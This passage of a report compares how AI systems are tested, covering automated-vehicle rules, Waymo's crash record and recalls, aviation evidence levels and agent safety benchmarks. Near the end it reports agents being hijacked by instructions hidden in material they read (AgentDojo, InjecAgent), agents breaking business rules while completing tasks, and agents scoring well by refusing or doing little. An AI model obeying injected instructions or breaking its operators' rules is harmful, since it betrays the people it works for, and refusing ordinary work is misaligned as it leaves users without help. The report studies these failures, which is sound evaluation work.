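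A simulator's match with physical tests on a dry track is little evidence that it will match them in spray from a lorry, which may affect the sensors in ways the simulator leaves out. The EU rules therefore require makers to define the conditions in which a simulator is valid and to show that its results match physical tests closely enough for the purpose. Assessors also consider whether its operators are properly trained, because someone who doesn't know a simulator's limits can misread its results even if the simulator is good.

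The UN rules take a similar approach. A June 2026 proposal would have makers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also records that in October the European Commission still listed testing and simulator credibility among the subjects for the next phase of work, so regulators evidently don't consider these parts of the rules finished.

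### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approval of automated vehicles in countries that recognise each other's approvals | Still a draft; likely to enter into force in January 2027 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | The same subject under a separate agreement whose members include the United States | Established in June 2026; countries still have to put it into national law |
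| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Driverless vehicles in set areas or on set routes, and automated valet parking | In force since 2022; amended in March 2026 |
| ISO 34502 | A method for scenario-based safety evaluation | Published in 2022; voluntary |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Authorisation and supervision of self-driving vehicles | Law since May 2024; the government has aimed for full implementation in the second half of 2027 |

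The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for both sets of rules on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The two texts are identical, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*, but belong to separate international agreements with different legal procedures.

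After the vote on Regulation No. 185, the United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member countries on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, it will count as adopted and enter into force at the same time. The regulation covers buses and lorries as well as cars (GlobalAutoRegs).

The other text became a formal global regulation with the vote, but it doesn't bind any carmaker directly. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith call it No. 26 in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains that each member country is expected to start bringing some or all of the regulation into national law. A country that can't has to give its reasons. China plans mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements, according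 to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

The EU already has binding rules for driverless vehicles, but makers have been able to use them only for small production runs, under a simplified approval scheme that limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared for lifting that limit, starting with valet parking, in which a car parks itself after the driver gets out. The Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) then covered valet parking in vehicles that makers produce in unlimited numbers.

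The valet parking rules set a different acceptance threshold: the car must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything that crosses or cuts into its path, without exception. It may go no faster than 30 km/h. Based on the EU's braking figures, a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 30 km/h but only 1.3 metres from 10 km/h. If a child could step out from behind a pillar 2 metres ahead, the car has to be driving slowly enough to stop within that distance. The tests place the smallest road user the car can detect in awkward positions, such as behind a bend or just after a ramp.

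ISO 34502 is a technical standard, not a law, that makers can use to organise their tests. It concentrates on motorway-type roads and on critical situations that are reasonably foreseeable and that a competent, careful driver could prevent. It separates problems with perception, traffic and vehicle control. A car cutting in is a traffic problem, low sun in the camera is a perception problem, and a gust of wind is a control problem. A test can combine them, because a cut-in that is easy to handle on a clear day may be much harder with the sun in the camera.

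Britain's Act also uses the careful and competent driver as its standard. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as such drivers and roads safer overall. The first aim could be met without the second if automated cars were a little safer than careful drivers but led to far more traffic. The Act itself contains no figure like the EU's 10.8 metres.

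### The safety case

The UN rules depend less on fixed tests than the EU's 2022 regulation does. Japan's representative explained at a March 2026 meeting that the rules rely more on the maker's safety management, a safety case and reports from vehicles in use than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity."

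A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose a maker claims that its car poses no unreasonable risk on motorways in daylight. One supporting claim might be that the car avoids every cut-in collision that a careful driver would avoid. The evidence might be 100,000 simulated runs and 60 track runs without an avoidable collision. In the argument, the maker has to explain why this evidence supports the claim. It might state that the simulator matched the track to within half a metre, and that the simulated gaps cover those in two years of motorway recordings.

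An assessor can challenge each step in the argument. If the recordings contain few motorcycles, the claim isn't yet supported for motorcycles, even if the system has avoided many cars. The maker can then collect more data, run more tests or narrow the claim. Authorities can also ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests, according to Sidley.

The main advantage of a safety case is that it can cover designs and places the regulator never thought about. A fixed list of tests might suit a robotaxi in Munich but miss the main dangers for a driverless lorry on a mountain road. The maker knows its system best, and a safety case makes it responsible for finding those dangers.

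But the maker also wants the approval, so it has little reason to dwell on weak evidence. A small authority may not have anyone who can spot what a 2,000-page document leaves out. If two makers choose different measures and different models of a careful driver, buyers and regulators will also struggle to compare their cars. The EU's combination of a safety case with a minimum set of physical tests therefore looks more reliable than a safety case with optional tests. The minimum set is short, but it includes track tests with a dummy vehicle, which a maker can't replace with a written argument.

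### Auditing the company

A test shows how one version of the software behaved on one day. Approval also depends on whether the manufacturer can keep the car safe as the software is updated, sensors wear and new kinds of traffic appear. The EU rules therefore require an audit of its safety management system, meaning the processes, training and tools it uses to find and fix dangers.

Suppose an engineer notices in a simulation that the car brakes late for motorcycles. An auditor would want to know where she reports this, who can stop the next software release, and how the company checks that a fix works without making something else worse. The auditor should also trace some real problems through the company's records to see whether staff follow the written procedure.

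A manufacturer that passes the audit receives a certificate valid for up to three years. The authority can check at any time that the manufacturer still meets the requirements, and must withdraw the certificate if it finds major faults that the manufacturer doesn't promptly address. The manufacturer must also arrange regular independent audits of its processes, for example every two years. It can keep confidential analyses on its own premises, but must let the authority inspect them.

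An audit helps predict how a company will handle its next problem. A company that traced and fixed its last ten faults will probably handle the eleventh better than one that lost the records. But an audit can't show that a particular car will brake in time, because how well a company is run doesn't determine how good its system is.

### Can a maker study for the test?

Much of the EU's test list is public. It includes a pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h and a cyclist who crosses at 15 km/h. A maker could tune its car to these test dummies and speeds, just as a developer can train a language model on benchmark questions. The car might then pass the tests but react badly to a child running at 12 km/h.

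Under the EU rules, the authority chooses the combinations of speed, position, road curvature and other settings to test, and it can ask for additional scenarios from the car's operational design domain. The pass criteria apply to all safety-relevant combinations, and for those not tested on the track, the maker has to convince the authority that the car stays under control.

Unannounced settings make it harder to tune a car to the test, but a small sample can still miss a fault. Suppose a car fails in 2% of the possible cut-ins where a careful driver would avoid a crash. Twenty track runs chosen at random from these cut-ins have a 67% chance of missing every failure. A thousand simulated runs would almost certainly include some of the cut-ins that cause failures, but they would reveal the fault only if the simulator reproduces it. It is probably best to use the simulator to look for weak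 spots and then have the authority, not the maker, choose which to repeat on the track.

The threshold can also leave out part of a danger. The EU rules require a car travelling at up to 60 km/h in a town or on a rural road to avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something such as a van hides the pedestrian, the car only has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. A car travelling at 50 km/h could therefore comply and still hit someone at 30 km/h. The rule can't require the car to avoid every such collision, because no driver could see the pedestrian in time to prevent them all. But a careful driver might have slowed down before reaching the van, and a maker whose car does the same gets no credit for it under this threshold.

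Coverage is harder to fix than tuning, because nobody has a complete list of what happens on roads. Suppose a maker's scenarios cover 99.9% of driving time. A thousand cars that each drive ten hours a day would still spend a combined total of about ten hours a day in situations the tests don't cover. Most of those hours would presumably be harmless, but the tests can't show which ones.

Defenders of scenario tests can accept that the tests don't cover every danger. A maker can restrict the operational design domain to conditions it knows well, and expand it as evidence builds up. Expert analysis can add dangers that haven't yet occurred, and reports from vehicles in use can add those that the experts missed. These are good reasons to start small, but weaker reasons to approve large numbers of cars at once, because a fault in shared software would affect all of them. The FIA's *First UN Global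 Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, accordingly calls the UN rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

### Why aviation asks for different amounts of evidence

Aircraft regulators have long based the evidence they require on how serious a failure would be. European guidance for large aeroplanes ranks failures from those with no effect on safety up to catastrophic ones, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people on board. A catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The limit is about once in 100,000 flight hours for a "major" failure, such as one that noticeably increases the crew's workload.

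The first figure is a hundred times stricter than the European Commission's suggested limit for automated vehicles, but the two measure different things. The aviation limit applies to a single type of failure in an aircraft that may carry hundreds of people, while the road limit covers all deaths per hour of a vehicle's operation.

Testing alone can't demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours, so aviation also strictly controls how engineers develop a system. When a failure of conventional software could have the most serious consequences, engineers must trace the code back to written requirements and test its logic very thoroughly. Software whose failure could cause only minor inconvenience needs much less of this work.

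Machine learning doesn't fit this method well, because an engineer can trace a line of code to a requirement but can't do the same for the millions of learned numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published proposals on AI trustworthiness for public comment in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, partly to bring the EU AI Act's requirements into aviation. Much of the evidence under the proposals concerns how developers choose and check the training data, how they train and test the model, and how people work with the finished system.

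EASA still ties the amount of evidence it requires to the consequences of failure. Suppose an airline uses the same image-recognition model for two jobs. In the first, the model reads taxiway signs and suggests a route to a pilot, who can see the signs herself. In the second, it finds the runway for an automatic landing in fog. A wrong suggestion in the first job would usually delay the flight by a few minutes, while a wrong answer in the second could kill everyone on board. The second job therefore requires far more evidence about the data, the training and the model's behaviour in unusual conditions. EASA has started with AI that assists people or works alongside them, leaving more autonomous systems until later.

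The same principle would make less difference inside a self-driving car, because a mistake in almost any part of driving can kill someone. A regulator could still ask for less evidence about the software that chooses a scenic route than about the software that recognises pedestrians. Valet parking is perhaps the lowest-consequence use of automated driving, yet the EU applies its strictest collision rule to it, because a car moving at walking pace can nearly always stop.

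## What Waymo's road record says about testing before release

A scenario test can show that a car avoids a particular collision, but not how often the car will hurt someone once thousands of copies are in service. *TeraSim* (2025), a paper on a traffic simulator, notes that real crash rates are hard to estimate from tests built from predefined cases. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has now driven far enough without human drivers to allow a comparison. Its record covers the ordinary use of an AI system that had already passed the company's own tests.

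### How many miles are enough?

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a death. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below

3/*n*

At an assumed human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* has to be 250 million miles. The US rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), and was about 1.34 in 2022. At rates in that range, the fleet would need 210 to 270 million miles.

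The 250 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. Measured against the human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a single death raises the requirement to about 395 million miles and a second raises it to 525 million. Even a car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death.

Injury crashes provide evidence much sooner. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities are in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet could show a lower rate after about 800,000 miles without one.

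### 271 million miles, mostly compared with city drivers

Waymo reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets, excluding freeways.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
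|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These rates work out at about 183 injury crashes for Waymo, where average human drivers would have had about 1,024. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the figures are 3 and 58. Chance matters more with such a small count. Three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of less than one to almost nine, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

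Waymo takes its own crash data from reports that NHTSA requires, and the data for human drivers from police records and state mileage figures. To make the two comparable, it counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars used, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The weighting has a large effect because the human injury benchmark is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates in the two places are almost the same (0.67 and 0.56).

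Waymo also raises the human injury rate by almost half because about 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%. The airbag comparison has no such correction and still shows an 82% reduction, so the overall finding doesn't depend on the correction.

Waymo can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day because it has no hourly figures for human mileage. Human crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at those hours than people do, the comparison makes them look less safe than they are.

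The comparison group is a bigger issue because it consists of all local drivers, and beating their average is easier than matching the "competent and careful" driver in the new UN rules. Waymo uses an attentive, unimpaired driver as a benchmark when it tests collision avoidance before release. But nobody knows how many miles people drive while attentive and unimpaired, so Waymo can't calculate such a driver's crash rate on real roads.

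Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. A rough calculation suggests it will soon have driven enough. Judging by the figures in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), human drivers in four of Waymo's cities were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles off the freeways. This is higher than the national death rate partly because a crash between two cars is counted once for each car. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's record would be clearly better if its cars had been in one or none, but two could still be luck.

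### What outsiders found

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body that insurers fund, read the reports on 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles. They judged that a reasonable person would not have told the police about 78% of them. They then compared the remaining driverless Waymo crashes, 64 in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, with human crashes in the same urban areas.

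Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. For injury crashes it was 81% lower (68% to 89%). In Austin, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, but that result comes from just two crashes.

Teoh and colleagues made their own judgements but relied partly on company data. No US rule requires companies to publish their mileage, so the researchers had to use Waymo's figures, and the operators wrote the crash descriptions. The study's simpler benchmark put the human injury rate in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, about a fifth of the human rate in Waymo's analysis. Under-reporting explains part of the gap, and most of the rest presumably arises because the study averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo's analysis concentrated on the dense streets where robotaxis work. The study found that Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco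 was 76% lower than the human rate, compared with 90% lower in Waymo's analysis. The reduction is large either way, but its exact size depends on the benchmark and shouldn't be given much weight.

Robotaxis are also often empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. In almost half of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) studied driverless crashes across all the companies that report to NHTSA. Someone was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of the human crashes, and empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap. Jang measured injuries per crash, not per mile, so the result doesn't mean that Waymo's advantage shrinks by 42%. Waymo's best reply is that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes.

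Insurance data show a similar result. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo collaborated on that analysis with the insurer Swiss Re.

This record is strong evidence that cars which passed Waymo's tests have far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers. It is weaker evidence that the tests are the reason, because nobody has put versions that failed the tests on the road for comparison. Waymo could check this better by predicting each release's crash rate in advance and comparing it with the result, but its safety data include no such predictions. Looking only at Waymo also leaves out companies that were less successful. Its rival Cruise had presumably tested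 its cars too, but it stopped driverless operations in October 2023, the month one of them dragged a pedestrian.

### Robotaxis in closed lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. This account of the problems that followed relies on Waymo's own chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) for the spring, and on press reports for the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
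|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into freeway lanes under construction; Waymo restricts freeway driving the next day |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software on 3,871 vehicles as part of a recall, and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
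| 1 October – 6 November | At least eight more closed-lane incidents; Waymo updates its software again on 6 November |
| Early November | Three cars enter a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California; another appears to try to get past a police car that is holding back traffic |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| By 17 November | Waymo pauses freeway driving nationwide |
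| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. The department noted that the November incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions in the spring. The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that freeway service had been running in five of the company's 13 operating areas. Waymo's own pause therefore went well beyond California's order.

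The two November recalls cover 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that one concerns closed freeway lanes and the other cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still developing a remedy (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

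Closed lanes were probably foreseeable. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* calls construction zones "a daily feature of American freeways" and concludes that the service wasn't ready for them. The Phoenix closures were planned in advance. A basic scenario test, in which a car approaches a signed ramp closure and must not enter, could have exposed that failure if the simulated signs were realistic enough.

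The May failure would have been harder to catch in testing. According to NHTSA's record, the software failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A car with the second fault might pass every test that contained only cones. The tester would have to add a hazard, such as a stopped lorry, and see whether the car drove through the cones to avoid it.

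Police directions were foreseeable too, and the EU's road tests already cover an officer's hand signals. Rolling traffic breaks, in which a patrol car slows a whole freeway, are less common, but police use them regularly. A simulator can easily represent one as a slow vehicle that nobody may pass.

The June update was supposed to help cars recognise construction zones, give them higher priority and slow down near them. Waymo presumably tested it against the spring incidents, so the autumn incidents suggest that those tests covered too few kinds of closure. It's unclear how badly the 6 November update did, because sources differ on the dates. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a recall notice that puts three entries a few days after the update, while *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates the three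 Route 101 entries to 5 November, the day before it. Without freeway mileage figures, it's also impossible to tell whether closed-lane entries became rarer per mile after June.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that events are independent, but the mistakes seven cars made on 18 May were not. A fleet with shared software can drive millions of miles without trouble and then have seven incidents at once when it encounters an unfamiliar layout.

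### A fault that arrived with an update

The school-bus problem is the clearest case of a missing test. US drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. Some Waymo cars stopped but set off again before then.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why some Waymo cars drove past buses. Waymo's software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then classified themselves as blocking the bus and drove past it. The old feature and the new prediction method could each have looked sound when tested separately.

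Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release went into wide use. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. The cars received 12 citations but did not hit anyone.

Children board school buses every school day, so the situation was foreseeable. In a simple test, the bus stops and extends its arm for a minute, and the car must not move during that time. The faulty release would have passed a simulated test that ended as soon as the car stopped. Running the full minute on both the old and the new release would have had a good chance of revealing the difference. Engineers call this a regression test, which checks that an update hasn't broken something that used to work.

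### Turning an incident into a test

NHTSA's recall records describe Waymo's software changes, but not which scenarios it added to its tests. The company says it validated the school-bus fix before release, but nothing public shows how. The following example is therefore hypothetical.

Suppose an engineer replays one of the May recordings exactly and confirms that the new software stays out of the closed lane. This test is necessary but proves little, because the software may have learned only to avoid that set of cones. She then creates related scenarios by varying the gap between cones, the car's speed, the light, the number of fallen cones, and the hazard the car is trying to avoid. A colleague keeps some of these variations secret until the fix is finished.

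As in the EU's track tests, she also has to check that the car isn't too cautious. For example, it shouldn't brake hard for spare cones on the shoulder.

The 3/*n* rule also applies here, with closures in place of miles. If the car stays out of the closed lane in 3,000 varied simulations, she can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 0.1% of closures like the simulated ones. Whether that is good enough depends on the size of the fleet. If Waymo's cars passed 10,000 closures a month, a 0.1% failure rate would send ten cars a month into closed lanes where construction crews are working.

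### A low crash rate and a repeated fault

The closed-lane incidents don't contradict Waymo's 82% figure. They caused no reported injuries, so they wouldn't count as injury crashes. The comparison behind that figure also excludes freeways, and its data end in June.

Even if entries into closed lanes did count, they would barely change the average. Suppose Waymo's cars enter closed lanes ten times in 20 million miles, and each entry has a 2% chance of injuring someone. That adds 0.01 injury crashes per million miles, which raises Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.68 and leaves the reduction at 82%. But the added risk falls mostly on construction workers, who get little benefit from fewer crashes at city junctions.

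The same failure happened in Waymo cars with shared software 13 times in spring and, after a fix, at least eight more times in autumn. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, argued earlier in 2026 for judging the technology by data from millions of miles and not by a single viral video or isolated incident (Smart Cities Dive). This is sensible advice about a single crash, which may be bad luck, but it doesn't fit a repeated failure like this one.

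The average crash rate matters most for deciding whether to keep a service running. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have about three more injury crashes per million city miles than its cars do, so taking the cars off city streets because of a fault involving freeway closures would probably do more harm than good. California let the city service continue. Nobody has published a similar comparison for freeways, so the average doesn't justify letting the cars back on them before the fault is fixed.

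A specific fault is a reason to restrict where the car may drive, at least until engineers have a fix. Waymo did this for flooded roads in spring 2026, after finding that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. It updated its maps and tightened its weather limits while it worked on the software, according to NHTSA.

The average is also a poor guide to whether a new software release is safe. Waymo pools most of its results across releases because dividing them would leave too few crashes to compare. If an update doubled the injury rate, the company would need roughly 15 million miles of driving to have a good chance of noticing from crashes alone. In the first half of 2026, its cars drove about 3.5 million miles a week in its four longest-running areas, so collecting that much data there would take about a month. Monitoring for traffic violations revealed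 the school-bus fault much faster, and a one-minute regression test might have revealed it before the software was released.

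## How these tests differ from general-purpose benchmarks and from one another

A one-minute test with a school bus could help Waymo decide whether to release an update, but it is too specific to help a bank evaluate a new chatbot. Anyone can use a general-purpose benchmark such as AILuminate to compare two chatbots, but a top grade is almost no evidence that a chatbot could help run a power grid.

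The sector tests also differ from each other. The table compares them with AILuminate and, in the last row, with a record of ordinary use.

| Test | Object under test | Source of scenarios | Environment | Measure | Acceptance threshold | Who runs it | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate (general-purpose benchmark) | A chatbot, with or without filters | Prompts on twelve kinds of hazard | None beyond the prompt | Share of responses that violate a written standard | None; grades are mostly relative to other systems | MLCommons | Grades for many models |
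| NIST's financial scenarios | An AI system and its users | Specialist interviews, then drafts by a language model | Left to the tester | Varies by scenario | None | No known user yet | None |
| Simulated markets, including Project Logos | A market full of AI agents | Researchers' price shocks and news | Simulated market | Pricing errors, volatility, similarity of trades | None | Central banks and academics | Academic experiments; none from Logos |
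| FCA's AI Live Testing | One firm's AI service | Real customers | Live service | Agreed for each service | None set by the FCA | The firm, with the FCA and Advai | None; evaluation due in early 2027 |
| CORST | Financial firms and their sector | Bank of England | Modelling exercise | Disruption to important services | Impact tolerance | Bank of England and the firms | Main themes, without firms' results |
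| Learning to Run a Power Network | An AI agent that operates a grid | Simulated weeks with line failures | Grid simulator | Costs, blackouts and, in some editions, warnings | None | RTE and partners | Scores from several editions |
| Mjölnir and Stormbreaker | AI models and agents for energy | Attacks and increasingly hard tasks | Test bed | Robustness, data leaks, point of failure | None | US Department of Energy, a national laboratory and users | None |
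| EU approval of automated cars | The car and its maker's safety management | Traffic data, crash records, expert analysis | Simulator, track and road | Mainly avoidable collisions | Set by law, with some room for alternatives | The maker and the approval authority | Rules are public; makers can keep detailed analyses confidential |
| Waymo's road record | Driverless cars in service | Ordinary traffic | Public roads | Crashes per million miles | None | Waymo and outside researchers | Crash rates and recall reports |

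### Objects, reference points and thresholds

A good result in one row can't replace a test in another, mainly because the tests cover different things. For example, a bank that recovers quickly from any outage could do well in CORST even if its chatbot gives customers bad advice.

Testers also use different reference points. AILuminate's grades mostly compare a system with other systems, while RTE's competitions compare an agent with one that does nothing. Waymo compares its cars with average drivers, and the EU's cut-in rule is based on how quickly a vehicle can brake. The choice can change how good a system looks. If three grid agents complete 30%, 45% and 60% of their test weeks, the best one wins the competition but still causes a blackout in two weeks out of five.

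Only the EU's car rules and CORST have an acceptance threshold or something close to one. In the FCA's live tests and on the energy test beds, the firm that wants to use the system decides whether the results are good enough. A firm that has spent months on a product can find almost any result acceptable unless it wrote down its threshold in advance.

### Completion under policy

Many benchmarks for AI agents count how many tasks an agent finishes. This is a poor measure for a bank or a grid operator, whose staff have to finish their work without breaking any rules. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, proposed a stricter score called completion under policy. A task counts only if the agent completes it and breaks none of the rules that apply to it. The formula is

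completion under policy = (1/*T*) × Σ *C* × *N*

where *T* is the number of tasks. For each task, *C* is 1 if the agent completed it and 0 if it didn't, and *N* is 1 if the agent broke no rule and 0 if it broke at least one.

Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 20 of those 90. Its completion rate is 90% and its completion under policy is 70%.

The benchmark has 375 tasks in three business applications and 3,057 rules, such as asking the user before deleting a customer's record. Levy and colleagues tested three agents that all ran on GPT-4o, which is now a very old model. On average, the agents completed 24.3% of the tasks but only 15.0% without breaking a rule, so they broke at least one rule in about 38% of the tasks they completed. Current agents would presumably do much better on both measures.

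The effect of adding rules may persist after those percentages are out of date. Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while ordinary completion hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the agents struggled to handle several constraints at once. That may be true, but scores would fall somewhat even if extra rules made no single rule harder to follow. An agent that keeps each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, will keep a single rule in 95% of tasks but all of ten rules in only 60%. A bank that tests its assistant against forty rules should therefore expect a lower score than a bank that tests against five, even if both use the same assistant.

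Scores also depend on how many attempts must succeed. Levy and colleagues counted a task as a success if the agent completed it in any of three attempts. When they required the agent to succeed and follow the rules in all three, the best agent scored 5%. A control room may get only one attempt at a switching step, so the stricter measure is closer to what a utility needs.

Completion under policy also doesn't measure how much harm an agent does when it fails a task, or how serious its violations are. In the example, the agent failed ten tasks, and its score would be the same whether it stopped without doing damage or deleted the customer database before giving up. The score also gives the same weight to a forgotten confirmation message and a breach of the N-1 rule. A utility should therefore count violations across all 100 tasks and sort them by severity.

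Testers also have to decide what counts as a violation. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) uses a similar score but counts only violations that take effect. If the policy software blocks a forbidden action, the benchmark logs the attempt without penalising the agent. This makes sense for testing a whole service, where the blocking software is part of the protection, but less sense for choosing a model. An assistant that tried to open the wrong circuit breaker fifty times would get a perfect record if the software stopped it each time, even though another utility might not have that software.

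Measuring obedience alone has the opposite problem, because an agent can stay obedient by doing very little. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-management software, 165 of the 555 tasks included something the agent must not do or change. Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3 120B had the best record on these prohibitions, obeying all that applied in 95.2% of those tasks, but it ranked 14th of 16 overall. A combined score for completion and obedience penalizes inactivity, but it can't distinguish an agent with 30 harmless failures in 100 tasks from one with 30 dangerous violations, since both score 70%. It is better to report completion and violations separately as well as together.

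### How 40 agent benchmarks vary

General-purpose safety benchmarks for agents are nearly as varied as the sector tests. The review by Li and colleagues classified 40 of them by how they create danger, what the agent can act on and how they evaluate the agent.

| Design choice | Number of benchmarks, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Environment | Isolated test environment 34; real tools inside a software container 4; live system 1; tools imitated by a language model 1 |
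| Scoring | Fixed rules 28; language model as judge 7; a mixture 4; human-written marking guide 1 |
| Main source of danger | Content the agent reads 13; other agents 9; incentives in the task 8; the agent's own tendencies 6; the user 4 |
| Treatment of usefulness | Safety only 24; safety and usefulness reported separately 12; one combined score 3; needless refusals tested 1 |

Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 measure only safety, and an agent that refuses every request could do extremely well on many of them. Only two of the 40 give more weight to more serious harm. None focuses mainly on reliability, such as whether an agent stays safe when a user rewords a request. A utility would have to add that test itself, because its operators will word the same request in different ways.

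The test environment also seems to affect the results. In one benchmark with real tools in containers, agents behaved unsafely in 50–86% of vulnerable tasks, even though the requests were harmless. In an older benchmark, where a language model imitated the tools, the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. Li and colleagues see this difference as a sign that unrealistic tests make agents look safer, but the evidence is weak because the tasks and models also differed. Running the same agent on the same tasks in both environments would show whether the environment matters, and an energy test bed would be a good place to do it.

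Models' safety rankings can reverse when a benchmark assumes a different threat. Across the four benchmarks that Li and colleagues ran, the rankings agreed less (Kendall's W of 0.10) than four random rankings would on average (0.25). xAI's Grok 4.20 was the worst of the models tested on AgentHarm, where the user asks for something harmful, but the best on AgentDojo, where someone hides instructions in the material the agent reads. Claude Opus 4.6 had an unsafe score of 0.06 on AgentHarm and 1.00, the worst possible, on AgentDojo.

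Those two benchmarks test different dangers, so they needn't agree. It's more worrying that two tests of hidden instructions also disagreed. AgentDojo's attacks almost always worked against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the sampled InjecAgent attacks never did. A buyer who saw only the InjecAgent result might have thought the problem was solved. Ten of the twelve models scored exactly zero on InjecAgent, so its scores could hardly rank them, which may explain part of the low agreement.

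One result in the review counts against tailoring every test. Models ranked in much the same order in four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, which include a bank and a travel service (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, was between 0.76 and 0.92). Changing the workplace therefore affected the ranking much less than changing the benchmark did. This supports layered testing, at least for hidden instructions, although all of these workplaces consist of office software.

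### Comparability and the shortage of specialists

Tailoring a test to a sector's equipment, rules and emergencies makes its results harder to compare. Suppose utility A's assistant scores 92% on A's own scenarios and utility B's scores 85% on B's. A may have the better assistant or easier scenarios. If both assistants were also tested on the same 50 scenarios, and A's scored 80% and B's scored 88%, then A's higher score on its own test would probably be due to easier scenarios.

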